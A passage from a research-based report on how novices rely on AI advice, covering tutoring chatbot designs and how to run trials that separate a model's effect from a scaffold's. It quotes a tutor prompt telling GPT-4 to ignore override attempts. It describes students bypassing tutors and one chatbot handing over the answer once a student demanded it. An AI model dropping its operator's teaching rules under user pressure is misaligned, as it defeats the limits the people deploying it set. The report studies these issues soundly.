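Clinicians in the trial also ignored much of the good advice they received. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28.4% of cases. Unlike the 2025 study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool. If trained clinicians often disregard sound warnings, designers shouldn't assume that novices will act on them.

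### Making people think before they accept an answer

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves when they make a decision. They might have to commit to an answer before they see the model's, wait for the model's answer to appear, or answer a question about it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist can interrupt a doctor who is about to act on a first impression.

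Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online workers. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some worked alone, and the others got suggestions from a simulated AI, presented in one of five ways.

- *Explanation*: the suggestions appeared at once, with the estimated change in carbohydrates and flavour.
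- *Uncertainty*: the same, with a confidence percentage when the system was unsure.
- *On demand*: participants had to click to see the suggestions.
- *Update*: participants chose an answer first, then saw the suggestions and could change it.
- *Wait*: participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestions.

The last three are forms of cognitive forcing. Together they significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the explanation and uncertainty designs, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

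People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them most. Being made to think helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than it helped others, so the users who most need help may gain the least. A novice who has no idea what is wrong with his tomato plant can guess before seeing the model's answer, but comparing the two won't tell him much.

The 2021 system gave short suggestions that people could take in at a glance, but language models produce long drafts and plans, which are harder to check. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people doing writing tasks with AI help. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and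 a control group did neither.

The paper concludes that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions may be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to which design worked. The study is only modest support for using cognitive forcing with novices, because a ranking of designs is weaker evidence than a clear improvement over the control group, and because most adults know something about writing, the task it used.

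*Who Does What?*, however, cites research in which cognitive forcing increased *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's advice.

### When caution makes people reject right answers

*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) quotes a common definition of appropriate reliance: "relying on the AI when it's correct, and relying on yourself when it's not". That is hard for novices, who may have no better answer even when they suspect the model is wrong. A warning helps them much more if it also offers a way to get the right answer, such as a link to the product's label or an expert's phone number.

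Reducing over-reliance can lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, novices who reject a wrong answer find the right one half the time, and those who reject a right answer always end up wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reflection step | 90% | 80% | 66% |
| With it, if novices become suspicious of everything | 80% | 60% | 62% |
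| With it, if they become better at spotting errors | 90% | 60% | 69% |

The reflection step reduces over-reliance by the same amount in both cases. A study that measured only how often people accept wrong answers would count both as successes, though people end up worse off in one of them.

Some people in *ChatBench* gave up right answers after using the chatbot, while many Oxford participants ignored right answers they had seen. General warnings to be sceptical would probably have led the Oxford participants to ignore more of them. It may be safer to ask users to reconsider an answer only when a check has found a specific problem with it. In the earlier worked example, that would interrupt users on 31 answers rather than 100.

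To measure how often people accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, researchers need to know which answers are right. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted plausible false information into a model's replies, then measured how much of it ended up in people's work. Planting errors guarantees enough wrong answers to study, but a full test also needs correct replies that people might reject.

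*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that acceptance alone can mislead, because someone may have reached the same answer without help. Researchers can ask for an answer first and then record how often people switch to the model's. For numerical answers, they can calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

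If someone first guesses that a plant needs 20 ml of fertiliser, sees the model's answer of 60 ml, and settles on 50 ml, the weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. This measures how much the advice changed their answer, but not whether they should have changed it. Asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so the measurement may change how people use the advice.

Questionnaires about trust can't replace these measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes trust and reliance as related but distinct, and notes that people may over-rely on a system by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision.

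### Checking what the user does

Someone doing physical work can receive a correct instruction and still carry it out badly. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) thought a camera-based assistant could help when they were too busy to watch everything. One suggested system would detect an open incubator door in an empty room and sound an alert where the scientist was working.

These were wishes, not test results. Spotting an error may also be the easier part. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, argues that help must also arrive before the error spreads, interrupt the user the right amount, and bring in an expert when the system is unsure.

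LabOS, which researchers at Stanford and Princeton developed with NVIDIA, is meant to catch errors as people work in biology laboratories. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that send video of the wearer's work to a model every 5 to 10 seconds. The model compares the wearer's actions with a written procedure. It can show the next step and warn of deviations, such as a lapse in sterile technique or a wrong incubation time. The comparison won't reveal errors in the procedure itself.

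The LabOS team first tested general models on more than 200 videos collected from seven researchers, in which five experts had marked the steps and errors. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only about 2 out of 5 at identifying errors. The team then trained its own models on laboratory videos, and the largest was over 90% accurate at detecting errors in videos held back from training.

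A single accuracy figure, even one above 90%, doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. A system that checks every 10 seconds makes 360 checks an hour. If 2% of those checks triggered a false warning, the wearer would get about seven false warnings an hour. Performance on recorded videos also doesn't show whether a warning would come in time to help.

There is much less evidence about inexperienced users. In one test, experts wore the glasses while making cells produce more of a certain protein, and the system then guided junior scientists through the same work. Cong and colleagues report that the junior scientists achieved "over 80% efficiency". They describe no comparison group of junior scientists working without the glasses.

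Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* adds that the junior scientists had one week of training with LabOS. Le Cong, who co-leads the project, said he couldn't distinguish their results from the experts'. A developer's impression is weak evidence, and a week of practice with an ordinary written procedure might have produced the same results. Junior scientists also have laboratory experience, so despite the headline they may not be novices in the sense used here. The result shows that people can succeed while using LabOS, but it doesn't measure uplift.

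Kourosh Darvish, a scientist at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved in the work, told the magazine that it was promising but that the field needed common standards for validation. Stanford University lists the platform for licensing as a "Lab Prototype".

A fairer test would randomly assign people with similar experience to the glasses or to the written procedure alone. A third group could wear the glasses and see the instructions, with the warnings recorded but hidden, as Penda did with AI Consult's alerts for its comparison group. Comparing the two groups with glasses would show whether the error checks add anything to the step-by-step guidance.

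## Guided workflows and tutoring designs

LabOS checks for mistakes and also leads its wearer through a whole laboratory procedure, one step at a time. This kind of scaffolding structures the entire task, not just a single prompt as a template does. The designer can set fixed steps, give hints in stages, withhold the answer, or have an agent do the work.

The man with the yellow tomato leaves would have a different experience with each.

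| Design | What happens | What he gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | The software has him check the pot for drainage holes, then the soil, then the oldest leaves, and names a cause at the end | Probably a correct diagnosis, if the steps cover his problem |
| Staged hints | The software suggests feeling the soil. If he is still stuck, it asks what happens to roots that stand in water, and finally it explains | A slower diagnosis and some practice at making one |
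| Withheld answer | The software asks questions and comments on his guesses, but never names the cause | More practice, or nothing if he gives up |
| Agent | A program reads a moisture sensor and controls the watering | A healthy plant, and no idea why it is healthy |

A designer has to choose between improving a novice's result today and improving what they can do later without the model. Researchers measure *assisted performance* while people have the model and *unaided performance* after they lose access to it. Most uplift studies report only assisted performance.

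Suppose people score 90% with an agent and 40% alone afterwards, while people with a tutor score 70% and then 60%. The better choice depends on how often they will have the model in future:

expected score = m · A + (1 − m) · U

Here A is the assisted score, U is the unaided score, and m is the share of future tasks for which the person will have the model. The two designs tie at 65% when m is one half. Someone who will nearly always have the model should use the agent, and a student preparing for a closed-book exam should use the tutor. The formula assumes that the model stays equally reliable, but someone who never learned the task will find it hard to notice when the model fails.

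People who assess dangerous capabilities may also need the unaided score, because users keep what they have learned even after a developer closes their accounts.

### The Turkish mathematics experiment

The best-known trial to measure both kinds of performance, published in a journal in 2025, involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute sessions for each class. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on exercises, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the exercises, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards the pupils' grades.

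The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had either "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4, or "GPT Tutor", which looked the same but had different hidden instructions. Each chatbot's score below is the average for the classes with books only plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

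| How pupils practised | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chat | 42.1% (48% higher) | 26.7% (17% lower) |
| Tutor version | 64.5% (127% higher) | 31.7% (about equal) |

The percentages in brackets are relative changes, which make the exam result sound larger than it is. The loss with plain chat was 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. A simpler, preregistered comparison gave a loss of 3.5 points. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but produced no detectable benefit in the exam, where the confidence interval ran from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

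With these numbers, plain chat is better than books alone under the formula for pupils who will have chat for more than about 28% of similar problems in future. This assumes that the loss stays constant over time, which a trial with an exam straight after each practice period can't show.

The pupils with plain chat did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less or performed worse, while those with the tutor version overestimated how well they had done.

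### What the tutor prompt contained

The plain-chat prompt gave GPT-4 the current exercise and told it to tutor the pupil and follow the pupil's instructions. The tutor prompt told it to ask to see the pupil's work before helping, to give as little information as possible at first, and never to provide the full solution. It also told GPT-4 to ignore attempts to override these rules. If the pupil gave the right answer without guidance, GPT-4 was to confirm it and ask for an explanation.

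The tutor prompt also contained material that teachers at the school had written for each exercise. In one exercise, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt included the answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps to reach it, a suggested opening question about the slopes of parallel lines, and a correction for pupils who thought the slope was 2 rather than 2/3.

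Without this material, GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked the plain version "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 exercises. The two chatbots therefore differed in the information they were given as well as in their teaching method. The checklist prompts in Ghosh's trials had the same problem, because they contained facts that a novice might not have supplied.

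A further analysis helps to separate the two differences. Bastani and colleagues estimated how the benefit of plain chat changed with the model's error rate on each exercise. Their estimates give

gain in practice score = 0.362 − 0.448 · L − 0.492 · E

where L is the share of GPT-4's answers that used wrong reasoning and E is the share with only an arithmetic slip. The averages were 0.42 and 0.08, which gives a gain of about 0.13, or 13 points. On an exercise that GPT-4 always got right, the gain would be 36 points, about the same as the 34 points for the tutor version in the same analysis. So the tutor's large lead in practice seems to come from the teachers' solutions, and hints alone might have given no lead at all. A current model would rarely fail at high-school mathematics, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a much smaller difference in practice scores.

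The researchers conclude that many pupils simply copied GPT-4's answers, which may explain the loss in the exam. When GPT-4 reasoned wrongly about an exercise, pupils did worse on that exercise but not significantly worse on the matching exam problem. If they had studied its reasoning, they should have repeated the mistake in the exam. In plain chat, 31% of pupils' first messages were "What is the answer?" or similar. By the fourth session, pupils using the tutor version most often began by proposing an answer.

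This evidence is only suggestive. On exercises that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The trial also didn't test a chatbot that had the teachers' solutions and revealed them, or one that gave hints without having them. It therefore can't show how much of the tutor's protection came from withholding answers.

### Answers, hints and persistence

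Later experiments did use a chatbot that had the solution and gave it away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In two of them, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. The third experiment had the same structure, with five reading comprehension questions before the chatbot disappeared and three after.

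Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on right answers. The researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Correct: had the chatbot | Correct: never had it | Skipped: had the chatbot | Skipped: never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
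| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstated the effect. The researchers left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the chatbot could reach three by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without the chatbot but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who struggled with fractions stayed in the chatbot group. The second experiment instead used a short unaided test at the start. The gap in correct answers fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

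At the end of the second experiment, people with the chatbot reported how they had used it.

| Main use of the chatbot | People | Correct afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had the chatbot | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start, and these figures don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The 37 people who ignored the chatbot had much the same experience as people who never had it, yet they scored 12 points higher. Most of that difference must come from who they were or from chance. The 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers could have the same cause. All the groups did about equally well on the opening test, but it had only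 three easy problems and could have missed differences in skill or motivation. Liu and colleagues say that this comparison isn't necessarily causal. A trial could test whether hints are harmless by randomly giving some people a chatbot that offers only hints.

The randomized comparison shows that access to the chatbot lowered unaided scores, but the reason is less clear. The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that people who copied answers practiced fractions less, which could lower their scores and make them skip more problems even if they were just as willing to persist.

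Each experiment took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. Participants also lost nothing by skipping, whereas someone with a personal reason to finish a task might keep trying.

### Homework with and without a chatbot

According to Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?*, a much larger observational study by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Wu Yanhui tracked 27,000 Chinese secondary pupils aged 12 to 18. About 80% reported using models such as DeepSeek. After six months, the users' homework scores had risen by 18%, and their homework time had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. In exams, they scored 20% below classmates who didn't use AI.

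The loss was mostly among pupils who rushed their homework. *Maakt ChatGPT je dommer?* ("Does ChatGPT make you dumber?"), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that about one pupil in five used AI as a tutor. These pupils spent as long on homework as before and kept their exam scores. The study covers September 2022 to June 2025 and had not yet been peer reviewed.

The researchers observed which pupils used AI but did not assign it, so the 20% is not a measured effect of the chatbots. A pupil losing interest in school might start copying homework from a chatbot and also stop revising for exams. The pupils who used AI as a tutor may have been more diligent pupils who would have done well with any tool. Tracking pupils over time helps rule out differences that were always there, but not changes around the time they took up AI. The study still suggests that the combination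 seen in Turkey, better practice and worse exams, also occurs in ordinary schoolwork.

Other experiments found that people can learn from a model's help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to mathematics problems with no hints, hints written by human tutors or hints written by ChatGPT. Only people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than people with none, but the two kinds of hints did not differ significantly from each other. Hindustan Times reports an experiment at Middlebury College in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without a chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored higher on tests and still had an advantage when they repeated the task a week later.

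### A structured protocol at work

Fixed steps can fail even when the only aim is to produce a better document. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, tested this in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., in 194 pairs. All participants had Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the conditions differed in how they were to use it.

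In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others followed a protocol of meeting in a video call, talking the plan through, and having Copilot write the first draft from the transcript.

In the second task, each person worked alone on a response to concerns about AI, including privacy and job losses. Before this task, people from the free-working pairs got standard training on Copilot's features. People from the protocol pairs instead got "partnership training", which taught them to treat Copilot as a thought partner or a smart intern, give it context and revise its answers over several turns. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the documents from both tasks.

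Pairs assigned to the protocol wrote worse plans, and far fewer produced a plan at all. In the second task, the best documents from people with partnership training were better than the best from people without it. The researchers report this gain only at the top of the distribution, so it doesn't mean the typical document improved.

Of the 165 people assigned to the protocol whom the researchers classified, only 37 followed it. Another 77 couldn't connect with their partner, and 51 met but didn't use Copilot together. The result is therefore good evidence of what may happen when a company imposes such a procedure, but we can't learn much from it about how well the procedure works when people follow it. Comparing the 37 with everyone else wouldn't solve this, because people who got the protocol to work may have been better organised to begin with.

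Another limitation is that everyone who had the protocol also had the partnership training and took part in the afternoon, while everyone else took part in the morning. The training came after the first task, so it can't explain the worse plans, but the time of day might. The better documents in the second task could come from the training, the time of day, or having just used the protocol. Isolating the training's effect would have required a group that had it after working freely on the first task.

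The analysis of the second task covers only 210 documents from 388 people, which adds to the doubt. If weaker writers in the afternoon group were more likely to hand in nothing, the remaining documents would look better even if the training had no effect. The grades were also sensitive to document length. On this evidence, an employer shouldn't expect much from partnership training, and should test a compulsory procedure on a few teams before imposing it on everyone.

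### How users bypass a tutor

Many of the Gap employees couldn't follow the steps, but students often don't want to. In an open chat window they can ignore a tutor's question and type their own. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens in 9,490 chats from nine datasets. Four of the datasets were research collections used to develop or test AI tutors, three came from real chatbots instructed to guide students, and two from real chatbots without such instructions.

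The researchers scored both sides of each exchange. A chatbot scored high if it asked guiding questions and gave small hints without revealing the answer. A student scored high for answering those questions or trying the suggested step, and low for demanding the answer or changing the subject. Students in the research collections mostly cooperated with the tutor, while students using real chatbots cooperated less.

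How the collections were made explains much of this. In the research collections, the tutor opens the conversation, which continues until the student solves the problem, and some of the "students" are language models. Real students start the chat themselves, decide what to ask, and leave when they like. In one chat from a self-study platform for science and engineering students, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, then provided it.

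Students lose little by ignoring a chatbot tutor's questions, because nobody will think them rude, as a human tutor might. They can also open a second window and ask an ordinary chatbot. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher and a staff member watched each class to prevent that, so the tutor version might protect students less when they use it at home.

Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing isn't always harmful, because it often means the tutor's approach doesn't suit the student's goal. A student who has solved a problem and wants to check one definition doesn't need five guiding questions.

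Some designs try to make help harder to skim. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction*, built a tutor that hides its hints and explanations under a cover the learner scratches off with the mouse. Eight doctoral students in computer science each studied one mathematical proof this way and another with plain text. On ten-question quizzes, they averaged 80.0% after scratching and 77.5% after plain text. This is a difference of two answers across all eight people, far too small to show that scratching helps.

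A stricter approach is to have the software, rather than the chat model, decide when to show a solution. It can withhold the solution until the student enters an attempt, whatever the student types to the model. Tutoring programs from before language models worked roughly this way. *Scaling the Authoring of AutoTutors with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how learning scientists designed the teaching method for such systems as a separate first stage. But Neagu and colleagues cite research from 2004 in which students got answers out of older tutoring systems by clicking through all the hints or guessing systematically. Students can also enter a random number as their attempt, so designers need to check whether they are really trying.

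### From a changed reply to a learning gain

Without special instructions, models rarely teach by giving hints. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to 203 students on a university AI course. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution | 55.2% |
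| Explained an approach that the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| Pointed to a relevant idea or the location of an error | 0.3% |
| Asked the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gave no real help with the task | 2.2% |

The automatic classifier mislabelled solutions as explanations much more often than the reverse, so the true share of complete solutions is probably higher than measured. Telling a model to give hints therefore changes its usual behaviour a great deal, and designers can easily confirm the change by classifying the replies again.

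To assess learning, Lee and colleagues used three exams that students took without the model. They first predicted the scores from earlier results and from what students had asked, then added how much direct help each student had received on average. The addition explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in scores, and none of the improvements was significant.

This doesn't mean that the amount of help is unimportant. More than 95% of the replies were solutions or explanations, so almost no students had learned mainly from hints and could be compared with the rest. Students also weren't randomly assigned to different amounts of help. The chats come from StudyChat, one of the nine datasets that Neagu and colleagues used, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence about how students behave.

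For a tutoring design to improve learning, the model's replies have to change, students have to respond to them differently, and students then have to do better without the model. The Turkish tutor version achieved the first two. GPT-4 gave hints, and pupils sent it more messages, spent 13% longer with it than other pupils did with plain chat, and increasingly tried their own answers. They also got far more of the exercises right. But they did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised with a textbook, so a developer who graded only the tutor's replies or only the practice scores would have overestimated the tutor's benefit.

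## Designing and reporting a trial that separates model from scaffold

Several studies described so far, including the Turkish tutoring experiment and Google's comparison of health chatbots, changed two things at once, so they can't show which change caused the effect. Researchers can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's if they plan for it before recruiting participants.

Suppose a gardening charity wants to know whether to build a guided interface for people with sick plants. It gives each participant a sick potted plant and half an hour to find out why it is sick. The scaffold is a checklist of things to examine, such as whether the pot has drainage holes, how wet the soil is and which leaves have changed colour. The procedure has eight steps.

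1. *State the target user and the effort level.* The charity wants to know about adults with no training in plant care who will spend half an hour on the problem.
2. *Fix the comparison.* Participants without the model may search the web, with AI answers switched off.
3. *Choose the arms*, meaning the groups that get different conditions. The charity uses four.
4. *Train participants.* Everyone gets ten minutes of practice with whatever they will use.
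5. *Freeze the conditions, or log them.* The charity uses one dated version of the model and saves every conversation.
6. *Check that people followed the conditions.* The charity finds out who really used the model and the checklist.
7. *Analyse the results as planned.* The charity publishes its main measure and its method of analysis before it sees any data.
8. *Report the conditions along with the result.*

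*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which adapts the rules of established fields into 33 guidelines, includes a useful test for the first three steps. Researchers should be able to state their result in one sentence that names the population, task, kind of access to AI, effect size, comparison and period. The charity can write this sentence in advance, leaving only the numbers blank. It isn't ready to start the trial until it can name the comparison.

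Researchers may be unable to recruit the people they most need to study. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that studies of misuse have to use students or professionals in place of real attackers, whose motives differ. One interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody tested.

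### The two-by-two design

The charity randomly assigns people to get the model, the checklist, both or neither. These success rates are invented.

| | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 25% |
| Model | 30% | 50% |

The checklist adds 5 points for people without the model and 20 points for people with it. The difference between these two effects is the *interaction*:

(50 − 30) − (25 − 20) = 15 points

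If the benefits of the model and the checklist added up, people with both would succeed 35% of the time. They succeed 50% of the time, perhaps because the checklist points them to details that the model can then explain. For example, a novice may notice that the pot has no holes but not know why that matters.

A cheaper trial might compare only the group that has both with the group that has neither. The difference is 30 points, which the charity could easily misreport as the model's effect, even though the checklist alone adds 5 points. Measuring what the model adds requires a comparison group that also has the checklist, and the uplift is then 50 − 25 = 25 points.

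If the charity is choosing between launching the whole package and doing nothing, the 30-point effect is still the number it needs. It should report this as the effect of the package, not of the model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this mistake among the threats to a trial and gives an example where one group gets AI and a structured workflow while the other gets nothing. It recommends giving the comparison group a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features switched off. In the plant trial, people without the model would see the same checklist on the same screen, with a box for notes where the chat would be.

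Some scaffolds have no part that works without a model. Software that rewrites prompts is useless to someone who has nothing to prompt, so a trial of it needs only three groups: no model, model alone, and model with rewriting. Clarifying questions are a harder case. The charity could give the comparison group a printed list of the model's most common questions, but the list couldn't adapt to the answers. Any benefit from adapting would then count as part of what the model adds, which seems right because adapting requires a model.

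### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / D²

Here D is the size of the effect the researchers want to detect, and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the groups being compared, where p is each group's success rate. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive 5% of the time if there is no effect. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size D if it exists.

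| Question | V | D | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the checklist help people who have the model? (30% against 50%) | 0.46 | 0.20 | 91 | 182 |
| Does it help them more than it helps people without the model? (the interaction) | 0.8075 | 0.15 | 282 | 1,128 |

Answering the second question takes about six times as many people in total, because it uses twice as many groups, each of which adds its own chance error, and the effect is smaller. The required sample grows quickly as the interaction shrinks. If the group with both succeeded 42.5% of the time instead of 50%, the interaction would be 7.5 points, and the trial would need about 1,120 people per group.

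*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample of a main effect, which here means the effect of the checklist averaged over people with and without the model. The rule holds when the two effects are the same size. In the plant trial, the checklist's average effect is (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5 points, and detecting it would take about 102 people per group. The interaction is somewhat larger, so detecting it takes only 2.8 times as many people.

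Few teams run trials this big. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, with a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. If the charity split 110 people across four groups, it would have about a 14% chance of detecting its interaction.

The charity may not need to estimate the interaction. If it has already decided to offer the model and only wants to know whether to add the checklist, two groups totalling 182 people are enough. An assessor who wants to measure the model's uplift among people with the checklist (50% against 25%) needs about 55 people per group. A team that can recruit 91 people for each of four groups could run the full design and report the interaction as an estimate. If the results matched the table exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about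 −3 to 33 points. That is too wide to establish an interaction, but another team could combine the estimate with its own results.

The guidelines also set the significance threshold for new claims about the effects of AI at p < 0.005 rather than the usual 0.05, because early studies set precedents and people may act on them. In the formula, 1.96 becomes 2.81, and the plant trial needs about 154 people per group for the simple comparison and 480 for the interaction. The stricter threshold reduces false positives, but with the same number of participants it makes a real effect easier to miss. In a trial of dangerous capabilities, missing a real uplift could be worse than a false positive, so an assessor may do better to check whether an uplift as large as the top of the confidence interval would be acceptable.

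Whether there is an interaction can depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose 37.5% of people with both the model and the checklist had succeeded. The checklist would then raise success from 20% to 25% without the model and from 30% to 37.5% with it. Both are increases by a factor of 1.25, so there would be no interaction in ratios, but the gain would be 5 percentage points without the model and 7.5 with it. Researchers should choose the measure in advance so that they can't pick whichever gives the more interesting answer. Percentage points are usually better for deciding whether to build something, because they translate directly into the number of people who benefit.

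### When the model changes during the trial

Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Nearly all were in the United States and only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews are a better guide to problems in academic and nonprofit studies than in company ones. Many of the problems the practitioners described come from using ordinary trial methods on a technology that changes quickly and is available to almost everyone.

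While designing a study, one interviewee's team noticed that public models could run code and install programming tools. Later, nominally the same model refused far more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. In a three-month trial, the first and last participants may be using different models.

The best protection against model updates during a trial is a fixed version that the developer promises to keep available until the trial ends. If no developer offers one, the researchers can record the version and date of every conversation and send the model the same few test questions each day to see whether its answers change. They should also spread each week's participants over all four groups, so that an update affects the groups alike. If everyone with the plain model took part in March and everyone with the checklist took part in May, an April update would look like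 an effect of the checklist. With recruitment spread evenly, the trial measures the average effect across the model versions in use.

Safeguards need the same attention, since a developer can tighten them without renaming the model. Whether they should be on or off depends on what the trial is meant to measure, but switching them off doesn't guarantee the highest score. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), notes that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages the model. An assessor who has the resources should test both versions. Either way, the researchers should count refusals in each group, because a scaffold that makes a harmless request sound more suspicious could fail only because the model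 refuses more often.

### Uneven skill with language models

Suppose that with the model, experienced chatbot users diagnose 45% of the plants and newcomers diagnose 15%. A group split evenly between them scores 30%. If chance makes one group 60% experienced users, it scores 33%, and 3 points of the apparent effect come from the mix of users.

Researchers can balance skill across the groups in a trial through *stratified randomization*, which means measuring skill first, sorting people into levels, and assigning them randomly within each level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends doing this for both chatbot skill and subject knowledge, and assigning people in small balanced blocks within each level if the trial has fewer than 500 participants. Skill has to be measured before assignment because someone who has just spent half an hour with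 a helpful chatbot may rate their own skill differently from someone who has not.

The practitioners also mentioned recruiting only people at a certain skill level, adjusting for skill in the analysis, and giving everyone introductory training. Training only the people with the model would mix the effect of the training with the effect of the model, as in the wet-lab biology trial. Training everyone before assignment keeps the groups comparable, but people in the comparison group then know what they are missing and how to use it. As a compromise, the charity gives each group equally long practice with its own tools, so people without the model practise searching the web. It should then describe its result as the effect of access to the model after ten minutes of practice.

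### AI in the comparison group

People in the comparison group of a language model trial can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. For this reason, one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating in language model trials, especially if the comparison group has internet access.

Suppose 20% of the people with neither the model nor the checklist secretly use a chatbot, and do as well as the people who were meant to have one. The group's success rate rises to

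0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%

The measured uplift in plain chat is then 8 points instead of 10. The charity would need 468 people per group, instead of 291, to detect it with 80% power.

Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and separate schedules for the groups. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit, without losing their pay, that they had used a chatbot. An amnesty is inexpensive and may reveal chatbot use that the blocking software missed.

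Some practitioners remove the people who broke the rules, but this can introduce a new bias. If the people who cheated were struggling most, those left in the comparison group are better than average at diagnosing plants, and the model will seem less useful than it is. If the people who cheated were the most determined, the model will seem more useful than it is. The guidelines instead make the main result an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares everyone according to the group they were assigned to, whatever they did.

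The charity can also estimate the effect of using the model by dividing the measured uplift by the difference in use between the groups. Everyone in the model group used it and 20% of the others did, so the estimate is 8 / (1 − 0.2) = 10 points, which is correct. This works only if the charity knows how many people cheated and if the assignment affects results only by changing who uses the model. The second assumption would fail if people stopped trying after learning that they wouldn't get the chatbot.

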